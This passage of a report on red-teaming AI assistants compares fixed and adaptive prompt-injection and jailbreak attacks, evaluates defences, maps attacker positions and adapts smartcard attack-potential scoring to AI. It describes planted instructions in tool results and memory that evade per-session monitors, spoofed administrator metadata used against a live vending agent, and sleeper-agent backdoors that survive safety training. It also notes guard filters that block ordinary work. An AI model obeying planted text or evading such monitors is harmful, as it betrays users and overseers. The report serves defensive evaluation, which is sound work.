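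The GPT-5 Mini columns are the strongest argument against relying on a fixed list. The template never worked on this model, even without a defence, so testing with it couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. A developer who added Protect AI's filter and measured 0% attack success might have wrongly credited the filter.

PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking too much.

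In this comparison, the template had one try per scenario and the search had up to 800, so the gap combines the effect of adapting with the effect of trying more often. Nasr and colleagues don't separate the two. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of monitors that read a model's internal activations, found that several adaptive steps worked no better than repeating the first step. To measure what adaptation contributes, a red team should give its non-adaptive attacker the same number of tries as its adaptive one.

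### What knowing the design adds

MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted text. The defence depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of MELON. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the paper and the implementation, it soon found attacks that avoided the check, and the success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore helped, lowering the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded in most scenarios.

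### People against the search program

The search program and the participants in the human competition attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search program broke 69% of them, while every combination was broken by at least one human participant.

This doesn't mean that a typical person beats the program. Hundreds of people could attempt each scenario, but the program had only one run, without restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, just ahead of the program, and the other two did worse.

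The share of individual human submissions that worked was far lower. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence, and 0.4% succeeded with it. MELON made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but with enough people trying, somebody still got through. The participants didn't know which defences were present, if any, so they lacked the inside knowledge that helped the search program.

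### The objection about unlimited computing power

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power. One could object that real attackers have budgets and risk losing their accounts, so a defence that fails only against a very determined attacker might be good enough for most purposes.

They reply that they weren't asking how much computing power an attack needs. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, as in cryptography. But they wouldn't call a defence secure in that sense if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

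In their data, when the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, which is far from unlimited. But against the filters, the search also had the advantage of receiving the filter's confidence score after each try, which most outsiders wouldn't see.

The reply justifies not calling these defences robust, but they may still be useful, since Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters can block unsophisticated attacks.

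### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose the company's red team draws 300 attacks independently from some large collection, and none of them works. If each attack has a probability *p* of working, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, this is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

If the true rate were 1% or more, the team would get such a clean result less than 5% of the time. This is what 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% means. As a rule of thumb, no successes in *n* trials gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials.

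At a true success rate of 1%, an attacker with 300 independent tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A red team that sees no successes in 300 trials can't rule out a rate just under 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes as many tries would very likely get in.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the attacks came from. If the team drew them from a collection of old jailbreaks, it has learned only about attackers who use old jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker moves to a different distribution after every refusal, so the 1% limit doesn't apply to them. Even for the original distribution, 300 rewordings of ten basic tricks provide much weaker evidence than 300 independent attacks.

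### Where fixed lists are useful

Fixed lists take little effort to run, and a developer can rerun the same list after every change to see whether anything got worse. Every model gets the same prompts, so the results don't depend on how hard a tester worked on each one. Fixed lists also represent unskilled attackers fairly well, many of whom copy a prompt they found online and give up if it fails.

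A current example is a set of 1,849 prompts that people wrote to get help with cyberattacks, described in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Each prompt is a single message, and together they cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. In September 2026 Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers, sent the prompts to six models. A response counted as a violation if an AI judge found it offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

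The worst model, which has open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. These differences are large enough that someone with no particular skill would probably notice them. The results provide little evidence about how the two best models would do against a person who reads the refusal and tries again.

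Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this directly by trying 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Responds to refusals | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
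| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search over rewordings | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row's rates count each template separately, while the other rows count each request once, so the table overstates the gap. The templates worked on at most about 1% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, assuming every success came from a different request. The adaptive attack still succeeded at least eight times as often on Opus 4.8 and 23 times as often on Fable 5.

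Fable 5.1 is the interesting exception. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the model, worked almost as often as the full search. A non-adaptive attack isn't necessarily weak, and a poor result from a fixed list may say more about the list than about the lack of adaptation. (A different attacker model produced the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the comparison with the older models is less certain.)

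### Newer tests with adaptive attackers

Later tests mostly agree with Nasr and colleagues that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the gap is not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With a Llama model, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points.

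The most demanding recent test is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the simple fixed attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025. Attacks that people devised in a public competition also become a fixed list once they are replayed, and by autumn 2026 these replays worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models.

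Kurakin and colleagues therefore built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and see one another's best attempts. They tested it on 100 scenarios in which planted text is meant to make the model use an unrelated tool. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant target, resisted the first 150 queries in 87% of scenarios and the full budget of 320 in 66%. Three open-weight models resisted the full budget in only 1% of scenarios.

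Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker against itself. Older and weaker Gemini models running the same attack didn't succeed in any scenario within 150 queries. A developer who had used one of those models would have found no successful attacks, even though the test was adaptive, expensive and, a few months earlier, up to date. The result of an adaptive test depends on how strong the attacker is, so a report on one should name the attacking model and state its query budget.

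These rates probably overstate the danger to users. The tool calls in the test were mostly harmless, so the target had less reason to reject them, and the team had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The test measures whether the model follows planted instructions, not how often an attacker would get a user's data.

Attackers can also adapt over a series of different actions. In *DREAM*, Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a library of 1,986 single attack steps across 349 simulated environments. An attacker model picks a step, observes what the target agent does, keeps any useful information and picks the next step. For example, it might use a customer number from one system to attack another. If it gets stuck, it goes back. The library is fixed, but the attacker adapts by choosing and combining steps in response to the target.

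Attack success rates against 12 agents ranged from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B. These rates are the share of single steps that succeeded, including steps on paths the attacker later abandoned. According to the study's summary, over 68% of long chains get past the defences, but the formula in its appendix doesn't count whole chains. A chain that needs only a few steps could still succeed against an agent that blocks most of them, and a high success rate could come from harmless early steps even if the agent stops every chain at the end.

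Lu and colleagues also added explicit safety instructions to one agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the success rate rose from 76% to 83%. Three runs without the instructions had stayed between 75% and 77%, so the rise may be real, but it comes from one agent and one set of instructions.

### Defences that held up better

Some defences have remained mostly effective against adaptive attackers. The best results come from checking what the model is about to do or say with ordinary program code rather than a model's judgement, because an attacker can trick a language model into treating an action as legitimate but can't change how code compares two strings.

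*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of thumb would put the leak rate below 0.02%, but it doesn't strictly apply because each attack built on earlier ones, so the trials weren't independent.

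*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with both kinds of protection. Its text-based defence stopped 94% of injections from a fixed list and 87% under adaptive attack. A separate check on who may authorise an action held in all 12 adaptive attempts, but so few attempts are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 22%. An exhaustive check of the authorisation rules provides stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on sampling attacks.

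*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which applies written rules to every action an agent attempts. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to fool the part of Progent that updates the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

The lower figure may reflect a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction made the agent less likely to follow it. They tested only one handwritten attack template, on a small model. They also work for a company that builds products on this kind of defence. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

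A guard that relies on judgement can still help. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its attack loop against the final version of SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents. Attacks succeeded less often than with no guard in all six risk categories. Their success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the hardest category.

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences, so the 12 they broke don't represent every known approach. Systems such as CaMeL have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions then can't change the plan, and the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. However, such systems can't handle some tasks, like reading an email and doing what it asks.

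Such checks could stop the example assistant from following a planted instruction to send private data to an unknown address. They would do much less against jailbreaks, because no simple rule can distinguish a dangerous explanation from a harmless one. The model and its classifiers still have to make that distinction, and an adaptive attacker can keep probing them.

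## Where the attacker stands: user, outsider or supplier

An attacker's position is the place from which they can influence the system, and it often determines which safety mechanisms they have to get past. Someone who attempts a jailbreak on the example assistant has an account and types messages to the assistant, while someone who plants an instruction never talks to it.

In most cases, the attacker holds one of four positions. A user writes the prompt. An outsider can only plant content that the system may read. A supplier can alter a component, such as the model's weights or a connector to an email service, before the company installs it. An insider, such as the engineer who sets the classifiers' thresholds, has legitimate access through their job.

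An attacker's position is separate from their knowledge. An insider in the sales department may know less about the classifiers than a hobbyist who has probed them for a month.

### What each position bypasses

The table applies the four positions to the hosted version of the example assistant.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What they still face | What they bypass by position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
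| User | Messages from their own account | Account controls, refusal training, both classifiers | Nothing |
| Outsider | Text on a page that the assistant reads | Any training to ignore planted instructions, the output classifier, checks on actions | Account controls and the input classifier |
| Supplier | One component, before installation | The company's inspection of new components, and layers from other sources | Whatever that component was supposed to enforce |
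| Insider | The settings and systems their job covers | Internal logs, approval by colleagues, and anything they can't change | Account controls, and the classifiers if they may change the settings |

The outsider benefits because the company designed most of its mechanisms with users in mind. The input classifier checks users' messages, but it doesn't check text on a web page unless the company also sends it retrieved pages. Account controls may hurt the innocent user, because the outsider has no account to suspend and any alert flags the user's account. Refusal training affects how the model responds to everything it reads, but forwarding an email isn't harmful in itself, so the model has little reason to refuse.

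An outsider usually can't see the assistant's replies and depends on some user's task leading the assistant to the right page. Outsiders can partly make up for not seeing the replies by opening an ordinary account and rehearsing the attack, so a red team that imitates an outsider should allow some practice queries.

How much a supplier can bypass depends on which component they supply. If they supply the weights, they could have weakened the model's refusal training, but classifiers from another source still check its answers. If they supply the input classifier, they could make it pass any message that contains a certain phrase, but the model could still refuse.

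### Four dimensions of an attacker

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers on the security of agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and keep memories. The survey describes each adversary along four dimensions:

- position: external (no access to the system, but able to plant content), semi-trusted principal (limited legitimate access, such as a malicious user) or supply chain;
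- knowledge: black-box, grey-box or white-box;
- goal: to extract private data (confidentiality), to alter the agent's behaviour (integrity) or to disrupt its operation (availability);
- persistence: one-shot, meaning a single interaction, or persistent, meaning a campaign over many sessions.

Chu places two attackers on these dimensions. One uses a model's gradients to compute a string of text that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The other creates a sleeper agent, a model with hidden behaviour that starts only when a trigger appears.

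| Dimension | Attacker who computes a string | Attacker who creates a sleeper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position | External | Supply chain |
| Knowledge | White-box | White-box, during training |
| Goal | Integrity | Integrity |
| Persistence | One-shot | Persistent |

The two attackers share a goal and have similar knowledge but require different tests. A red team can imitate the first by sending strings to the model. Sending strings to a sleeper agent will probably reveal nothing unless the team happens to include the trigger. In a hypothetical case from the survey, a financial adviser agent gives sound advice during testing. After release, a marker in its system prompt makes it slightly favour certain securities, and no single recommendation looks badly wrong. Further safety training may not help, because trained triggers survived it in an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which Chu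 cites.

The survey's position labels are rough. Under its definition a malicious user is a semi-trusted principal, but it labels jailbreaking as external. It also has no separate position for insiders. The nearest match is the operator, in a list of six actors that also includes developers, users, peer agents, supply-chain actors and the environment. The operator is the business that sets up the agent and decides which tools it connects to and what it logs, so a corrupt employee there could do a lot of damage. A threat model is clearer if it adds a sentence to the label saying exactly what the attacker can access.

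Chu's explanation of why outsiders do so well is more useful. An agent should trust its developer most, then the operator, then the user, and the environment least, but in practice most agents treat text returned by a tool as though it came from someone with authority. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every surveyed attack on agents' tool use to it. Nobody else checked how Chu classified the papers, so this is one expert's reading.

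Chu also proves that a defence which reads only one kind of data adds nothing against an attack that leaves no trace in that data. This follows almost directly from the assumption, but it gives red teams a quick way to check a table like the one above. For each mechanism, they can ask whether the attacker's material ever reaches it.

Some threat models treat the deployed model itself as the adversary.

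### How one attempt becomes persistent

In a chatbot without memory, a planted instruction stops mattering when the conversation ends. An agent that works on a task for hours may read a page containing a planted instruction early on and keep the text in context through every later step, so the instruction could take effect at any of them. If the agent has long-term memory, the instruction could also affect later tasks.

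Chu sorts attacks by how long after planting they cause harm. The harm can come within the same call to the model, later in the same session, or in a later session after the agent has stored the planted text. The fourth category is not bounded by sessions and includes sleeper agents and gradual drift in an agent that keeps absorbing biased material.

An attacker can evade monitoring by planting an instruction that takes effect in a later session. In a hypothetical case, a customer sends a helpdesk agent a receipt with a hidden instruction about future refunds. The agent includes the instruction in a summary it saves to memory, then answers the ticket normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the memory while handling another request and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Both sessions look routine in the logs, and a monitor that examines one session at a time could not connect them. To catch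 the attack, the company would need to audit what the agent writes to memory and where each entry came from.

Memory also multiplies attempts. Suppose a stored instruction has a 1% chance of working each time the assistant retrieves it. Over 100 retrievals, the chance that it works at least once is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

if the retrievals are independent. They probably aren't, since the text is the same each time, and the real figure could be much lower. Still, the attacker has made only one attempt, and ordinary customers have unwittingly supplied the others. A limit on attempts per account would not catch this.

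The survey's persistence dimension combines how long the attacker keeps working with how long the effect lasts. The customer with the receipt acted once and left, so a company that looks for repeated suspicious activity would miss them. A threat model should state the two durations separately.

Attackers may not need much control to plant something lasting. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and stored its entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure harm. In another experiment, five planted documents in a collection of more than 10,000 corrupted the targeted answers over 90% of the time.

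The survey places its papers on a grid of seven parts of an agent system and four kinds of delay. Some papers fit in more than one place, so there are 144 placements, 105 of which concern harm within a single session. The survey found no benchmark that tests the longer delays, so a good benchmark score is very weak evidence for the safety of an agent that remembers its customers.

### GPT-Red as a specified attacker

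OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red, its model trained to attack other models, describes the attacker's position more precisely than most papers do. In attacks that use planted instructions, GPT-Red is an outsider with the following limits.

| Part of the threat model | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Changes | One tool response, or a small set of unprivileged files, such as one search result or a downloaded report |
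| Off limits | Privileged files and tool responses, such as the user's file of standing instructions for the agent |
| Information beforehand | Usually the user's latest message and the original text at the place of the attack |
| Queries | A limited number, to the target model as a black box |
| Information afterwards | Sometimes everything the target did, and often the probabilities of its tokens |
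| Goals | For example, leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code or deleting files |

The training program enforces most of these limits. It inserts GPT-Red's text at a place chosen in advance, so GPT-Red can't edit anything else. It may also cap the text's length or require it to match the format of a genuine tool response. Language models and ordinary code then check each attack, and invalid attacks earn no reward. Without these checks, a model trained for success could learn to win by changing things that no real outsider can reach. OpenAI considers the checks highly effective, but bases this on a qualitative assessment.

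GPT-Red has better information than most outsiders would. Few people who plant text on a web page know what the user has just asked, and even fewer can see the target's token probabilities.

GPT-Red acted as an outsider in the exercise where it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table shows GPT-5.6's results in several tests.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attacker's position | Result |
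|---|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same exercise | Outsider | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks people had written for the original 2025 competition | Outsider | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks left out of training | Outsider | The model held up in just over 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the set |
| GPT-Red's messages meant to override higher-priority instructions | User | The model failed on 0.05% |
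| Messages that imitate the model's own reasoning | User | The model held up in 95.9% of cases, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

OpenAI calls the attacks in the last two rows "direct prompt injections". They involve no third party, so the attacker is in the position of a user or sometimes an operator. The 0.05% that OpenAI reports in its announcement is by far the lowest success rate for newly generated attacks, but it doesn't measure resistance to text planted by an outsider.

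The outsider results also vary widely, mainly because of how OpenAI selected the attacks and tasks. For one set, it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* similarly reports that over 90% of some of the strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6.

The improvement looks real, but GPT-5.6 has learned to resist the particular attacker model used to test it. An attacker model that uses different tactics might succeed more often. The replayed human attacks come from a different source, but they are a fixed set.

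GPT-Red also attacked a live system. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do real work, had built an agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talk with customers on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

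The attacker started as a customer but used false metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator, so the agent treated it as something closer to an operator. Messages that imitate a model's own reasoning work similarly, because the model treats them as conclusions it has already reached. An attacker's real position limits what they can write, but the effect of that writing depends partly on the position the system attributes to them.

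The false reasoning attack didn't require OpenAI's resources. According to MIT Technology Review, a separate team came up with a very similar attack around the same time, as part of its winning entry in an OpenAI hackathon.

### What one altered tool response leaves out

A test that lets the attacker alter one tool response guarantees that the planted text reaches the target, whereas a real outsider has to get it there. The 4% is therefore roughly the success rate once the agent has opened the attacker's page, and the rate across all pages an attacker plants would be lower.

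The exercise also makes GPT-5.6 look more vulnerable than it would be in use, because OpenAI left out the defences that surround the model in its products and GPT-Red could see its own failed attempts.

Other omissions instead understate the threat. An attacker who controls several websites could make them confirm one another, so that an agent that cross-checks its sources still gets the wrong answer. The scoring covers only the target's behavior during the rest of the same task, so it misses an instruction that enters memory and takes effect weeks later.

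The test also excludes suppliers, since GPT-Red may change what a search returns but not how the search tool works. Chu describes malicious tool providers that hide instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads before calling the tool. One real incident in the survey involved a connector for the email service Postmark that leaked messages through blind copies. An agent that ignored every planted instruction could still lose data this way, because the connector itself leaks it.

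GPT-Red has weaknesses even when it attacks from its own position. OpenAI gave it less training on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. MIT Technology Review reports that it is poor at back-and-forth attacks, which human attackers would find easy, and that people still find attacks it misses. OpenAI gives GPT-Red some of those missed attacks and asks for variations.

### Vetted users and the same model with fewer safeguards

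Users can have different access to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Fable's classifiers block high-risk security work such as penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They also block most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When a request is blocked, a weaker model answers instead. The classifiers inevitably affect legitimate professionals, although early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1.

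Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security work.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, development of attack tools | 75 |
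| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Individuals need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations in the upper two tiers must attest that they use background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

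This arrangement creates another class of attacker, the person who misuses vetted access. They could be a fraudulent applicant, a dishonest employee of an approved firm, or a thief with an approved user's login. All three would meet fewer classifier blocks than an ordinary user, so more of the protection has to come from identity checks, login rules and logs. CSET's smooth talker, who persuades an employee to open the vault, is a better model for them than the burglar. Jailbreak prompts don't test whether a false application gets through, so a red team would need to test that separately.

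Some of the programme's rules are easier to enforce than others. Anthropic automatically suspends access if an organisation exceeds its user limit, but an attestation about background checks depends much more on the organisation's honesty.

An attacker can also stand between the public and the vetted user. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. An approved firm may also get permission to do security work for clients, who receive finished results and never prompt the model. A malicious client would have to deceive the firm's staff and could not keep rewording a prompt until the model complied.

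Test results only partly carry over between the two forms. Refusal to follow planted instructions comes largely from the shared weights, so testing it on one form should help predict how the other behaves. A test of Fable's cybersecurity classifiers provides little evidence about Mythos, because approved users there have looser safeguards. The outsider also has more to gain from attacking a vetted user's agent, because a successful prompt injection could take over a session with permission to develop attack tools.

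Monitoring vetted customers is harder if they want privacy. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes a new system that lets enterprise customers keep 30 days of prompts and responses on their own servers. Automated checks look for signs of cyberattacks and alert both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the data behind the alert. This works reasonably well if the attacker is one dishonest employee, since the employer can investigate, but an employer that is itself the attacker would learn from the alert that it had been detected.

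## Skill, time and money: grading the effort of an attack

Two users of the example assistant can have the same access and knowledge, yet one gives up after an evening while the other pays a team to keep trying for three months. Nasr and colleagues set this difference aside by assuming plenty of computing power, but a company deciding how much protection is enough needs to know how much skill, time and money it takes to break a defence.

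### How certifiers score smartcards

A smartcard stores secrets, such as the keys in a bank card, on a chip that the attacker may own. Before a card is certified, a laboratory attacks it and scores the effort of the least demanding attack that works. This score is called the attack potential. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the scoring rules for the EU's certification scheme. The figures below come from version 2 (February 2025), which carries a notice that the European Commission had not yet adopted it.

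The laboratory scores each attack in two phases. Identification covers creating the attack, showing that it succeeds, and writing a script that describes every step. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another card, and ENISA assumes that a different person does this using the script. The general methodology behind the scheme doesn't separate the two phases, but smartcard certifiers do because a bank needs to know how much effort an attack takes to invent and how much it takes to repeat once the script is on the internet.

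| Factor | Level (points for identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour (0/0), under a day (1/3), under a week (2/4), under a month (3/6), over a month (5/8), over four months (6/10) |
| Expertise | Layman (0/0), proficient (2/2), expert (5/4), experts in several fields (7/6) |
| Knowledge of the target | Public (0/0), restricted (2/2), sensitive (4/3), critical (6/5), known to only a few individuals (9/not practical) |
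| Access | Under 10 cards (0/0), under 30 (1/2), under 100 (2/4), over 100 (3/6) |
| Equipment | None (0/0), standard (1/2), specialised (3/4), bespoke (5/6), several kinds of bespoke (7/8) |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed (0), restricted (2), sensitive (5), critical (9), identification only |

A proficient attacker can follow published procedures and adjust the settings, while an expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones. The developer shares restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, while sensitive information is kept within particular teams inside the company. Equipment is graded mainly by purchase price, with anything up to €10,000 classed as standard and anything over €200,000 as bespoke.

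The laboratory adds up both columns. A card gets no rating if an attack worth 15 points or fewer succeeds against it. A total of 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. If any factor is "not practical", the rating is high regardless of the other points.

Whether an attack is practical depends on how people use the card. An attack that takes a week to extract a card's own keys is useless if the bank deactivates them within days of the card's loss. But if the card holds a key shared by the whole system, even an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile.

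The points look more exact than they are. Evaluators seldom spend more than three months on a card, and they often estimate the exploitation phase without carrying it out. The developer can challenge the result, and if the parties can't agree, the certification body decides.

### An invented attack, scored

The following attack is hypothetical, and ENISA's tables were not designed for chatbots. An expert spends three weeks looking for a wording that gets forbidden answers from the hosted assistant. The expert uses public information and an ordinary computer, and goes through 12 accounts because the company keeps suspending them. Each account counts here as one card. The expert then posts the wording online, where anyone with an account can paste it in.

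| Factor | Finding the wording | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 3 | A few minutes | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access | 12 accounts | 1 | One account | 0 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer | 1 | Ordinary computer | 2 |
| Special samples | Not needed | 0 | Not applicable | – |

Finding the wording scores 3 + 5 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 10. Repeating it scores 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The total is 12, so a smartcard with this weakness would get no rating, despite three weeks of expert work.

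Now suppose the wording can't be copied, perhaps because the company gives every account a slightly different filter, so each new attacker has to repeat the expert's work. Exploitation then scores 6 for time, 4 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 2 for accounts and 2 for equipment, which makes 14. The total rises to 24, or enhanced-basic, even though the first attacker does the same work in both cases.

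A jailbreak that needs only public knowledge and an ordinary computer, and that anyone can repeat within the hour, can't rate above basic on these tables, however hard it was to find. If experts from several fields needed five months and more than 100 accounts to find it, identification would score 6 + 7 + 0 + 3 + 1 = 17, and the total with easy copying would be 19, the highest score such a jailbreak can get.

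### Which factors keep their meaning

Knowledge of the target carries over well. For example, the list of topics that a company's classifiers block might be rated public and the classifiers' design sensitive. ENISA also has a sensible rule that information a developer gives an authorised laboratory keeps its classification, so an attack that relies on it still earns the points for obtaining it. This partly answers the complaint that government red-teamers know more than any real attacker, because they can use what they know and still score the effort an outsider would need.

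The same applies to special samples, which are cards with some protection switched off or with secrets the evaluator already knows. Their closest equivalent in AI testing is the unprotected version of a model that a developer lends to a red team. The evaluator calculates two scores for the attack. The first is an estimate for an attacker without the samples, and the second covers the work actually done plus points for obtaining the samples. The evaluator normally uses the lower score.

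There is an exception if a similar product with fewer protections, which ENISA calls a "sibling product", is already on the market, because an attacker can practise on that instead. The example company's downloadable weights are a sibling product if the hosted service runs on the same model. Publishing them could reduce the points for a practice model from nine to zero, or to two if few people realise that the download can be used this way.

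Expertise is still a meaningful factor in the identification phase, but much less so in exploitation, where a script carries out the attack. Time is harder to grade because an attacker with enough money can run many copies of an automated attack at once, so a month of attempts might take an afternoon. The attacker then spends money instead of time, but the scheme has no factor for running costs. Its price limits for equipment don't help much either, because an attacker can rent computing power by the hour. ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider a rating if the equipment can be rented, but even a high-end graphics card counts as standard equipment.

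Access carries over worst to AI models. A laboratory may ruin dozens of cards before an attack works, so the number of cards is a fair measure of cost. Copies of weights that anyone can download are free. For a hosted service, the nearest equivalent is the number of accounts, whose price depends on how carefully the company checks identities. Neither the number of copies nor the number of accounts measures the number of queries, which strongly affected attack success rates in the tests described earlier.

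### When anyone can copy the finding

ENISA has already dealt with findings that take no effort to reuse. If an attacker extracts a master key that every card shares, the exploitation phase scores no points, because the script can contain the key. A jailbreak wording that works from any account is very similar. Scored this way, the invented attack would get 10 points instead of 12.

The assumption that everybody gets the script is a worst case. ENISA itself points out that rival criminal organisations may not share a profitable attack. A red team that assumes instant sharing will therefore overestimate some risks, especially those from jailbreaks that could be sold.

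Developers of hosted systems can also make a script go out of date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If the company in the example blocks the posted wording within a day, most people who try to copy the attack will get nothing. A company can't do this if it never hears about the wording, and neither can a publisher of downloadable weights, because people keep the copies they have.

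A draft scheme for rating jailbreaks also rates how easy a jailbreak is to find separately from how easy it is to repeat. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the scheme, which comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each jailbreak is rated from zero to three on four criteria: how much capability it adds beyond what attackers can already get, how many kinds of cyberattack it covers, how easy it is to discover and how easy it is to deploy. The first two ratings measure severity and the last two measure likelihood.

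The Forum gives most weight to the capability a jailbreak adds. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero on this, however easy it is, because black-market services already sell such attacks. ENISA's points measure only effort. The Forum's proposal is at version 1.0, and the Forum advises against relying on it while it takes comments until December 21.

### A French scale for attacks on AI

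Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from two French industry groups, applies factors much like ENISA's directly to AI. It rates the time, resources, expertise, knowledge of the system and access that an attack requires. Each gets a score from 1 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack. The average, rounded to a whole number, is the attack's "technical ease":

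technical ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5.

For time, a 3 means a few hours to a day, and a 1 means several weeks to several months. For resources, a 3 means the attack is within an amateur's means, and a 1 means it is likely to need the resources of a state. For access, a 3 means any member of the public could do it, and a 1 means it requires an insider with high privileges.

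The white paper's sheet on jailbreaks (which it treats as a form of prompt injection) gives 3 for every factor except expertise, which gets 2. The average is 14/5 = 2.8, which rounds to 3, or "high" ease. Another sheet covers tampering with the database an assistant retrieves documents from. Time, resources, expertise and knowledge all get 3, but access gets 1 because the attacker must be a privileged insider. The average is 13/5 = 2.6, which also rounds to 3.

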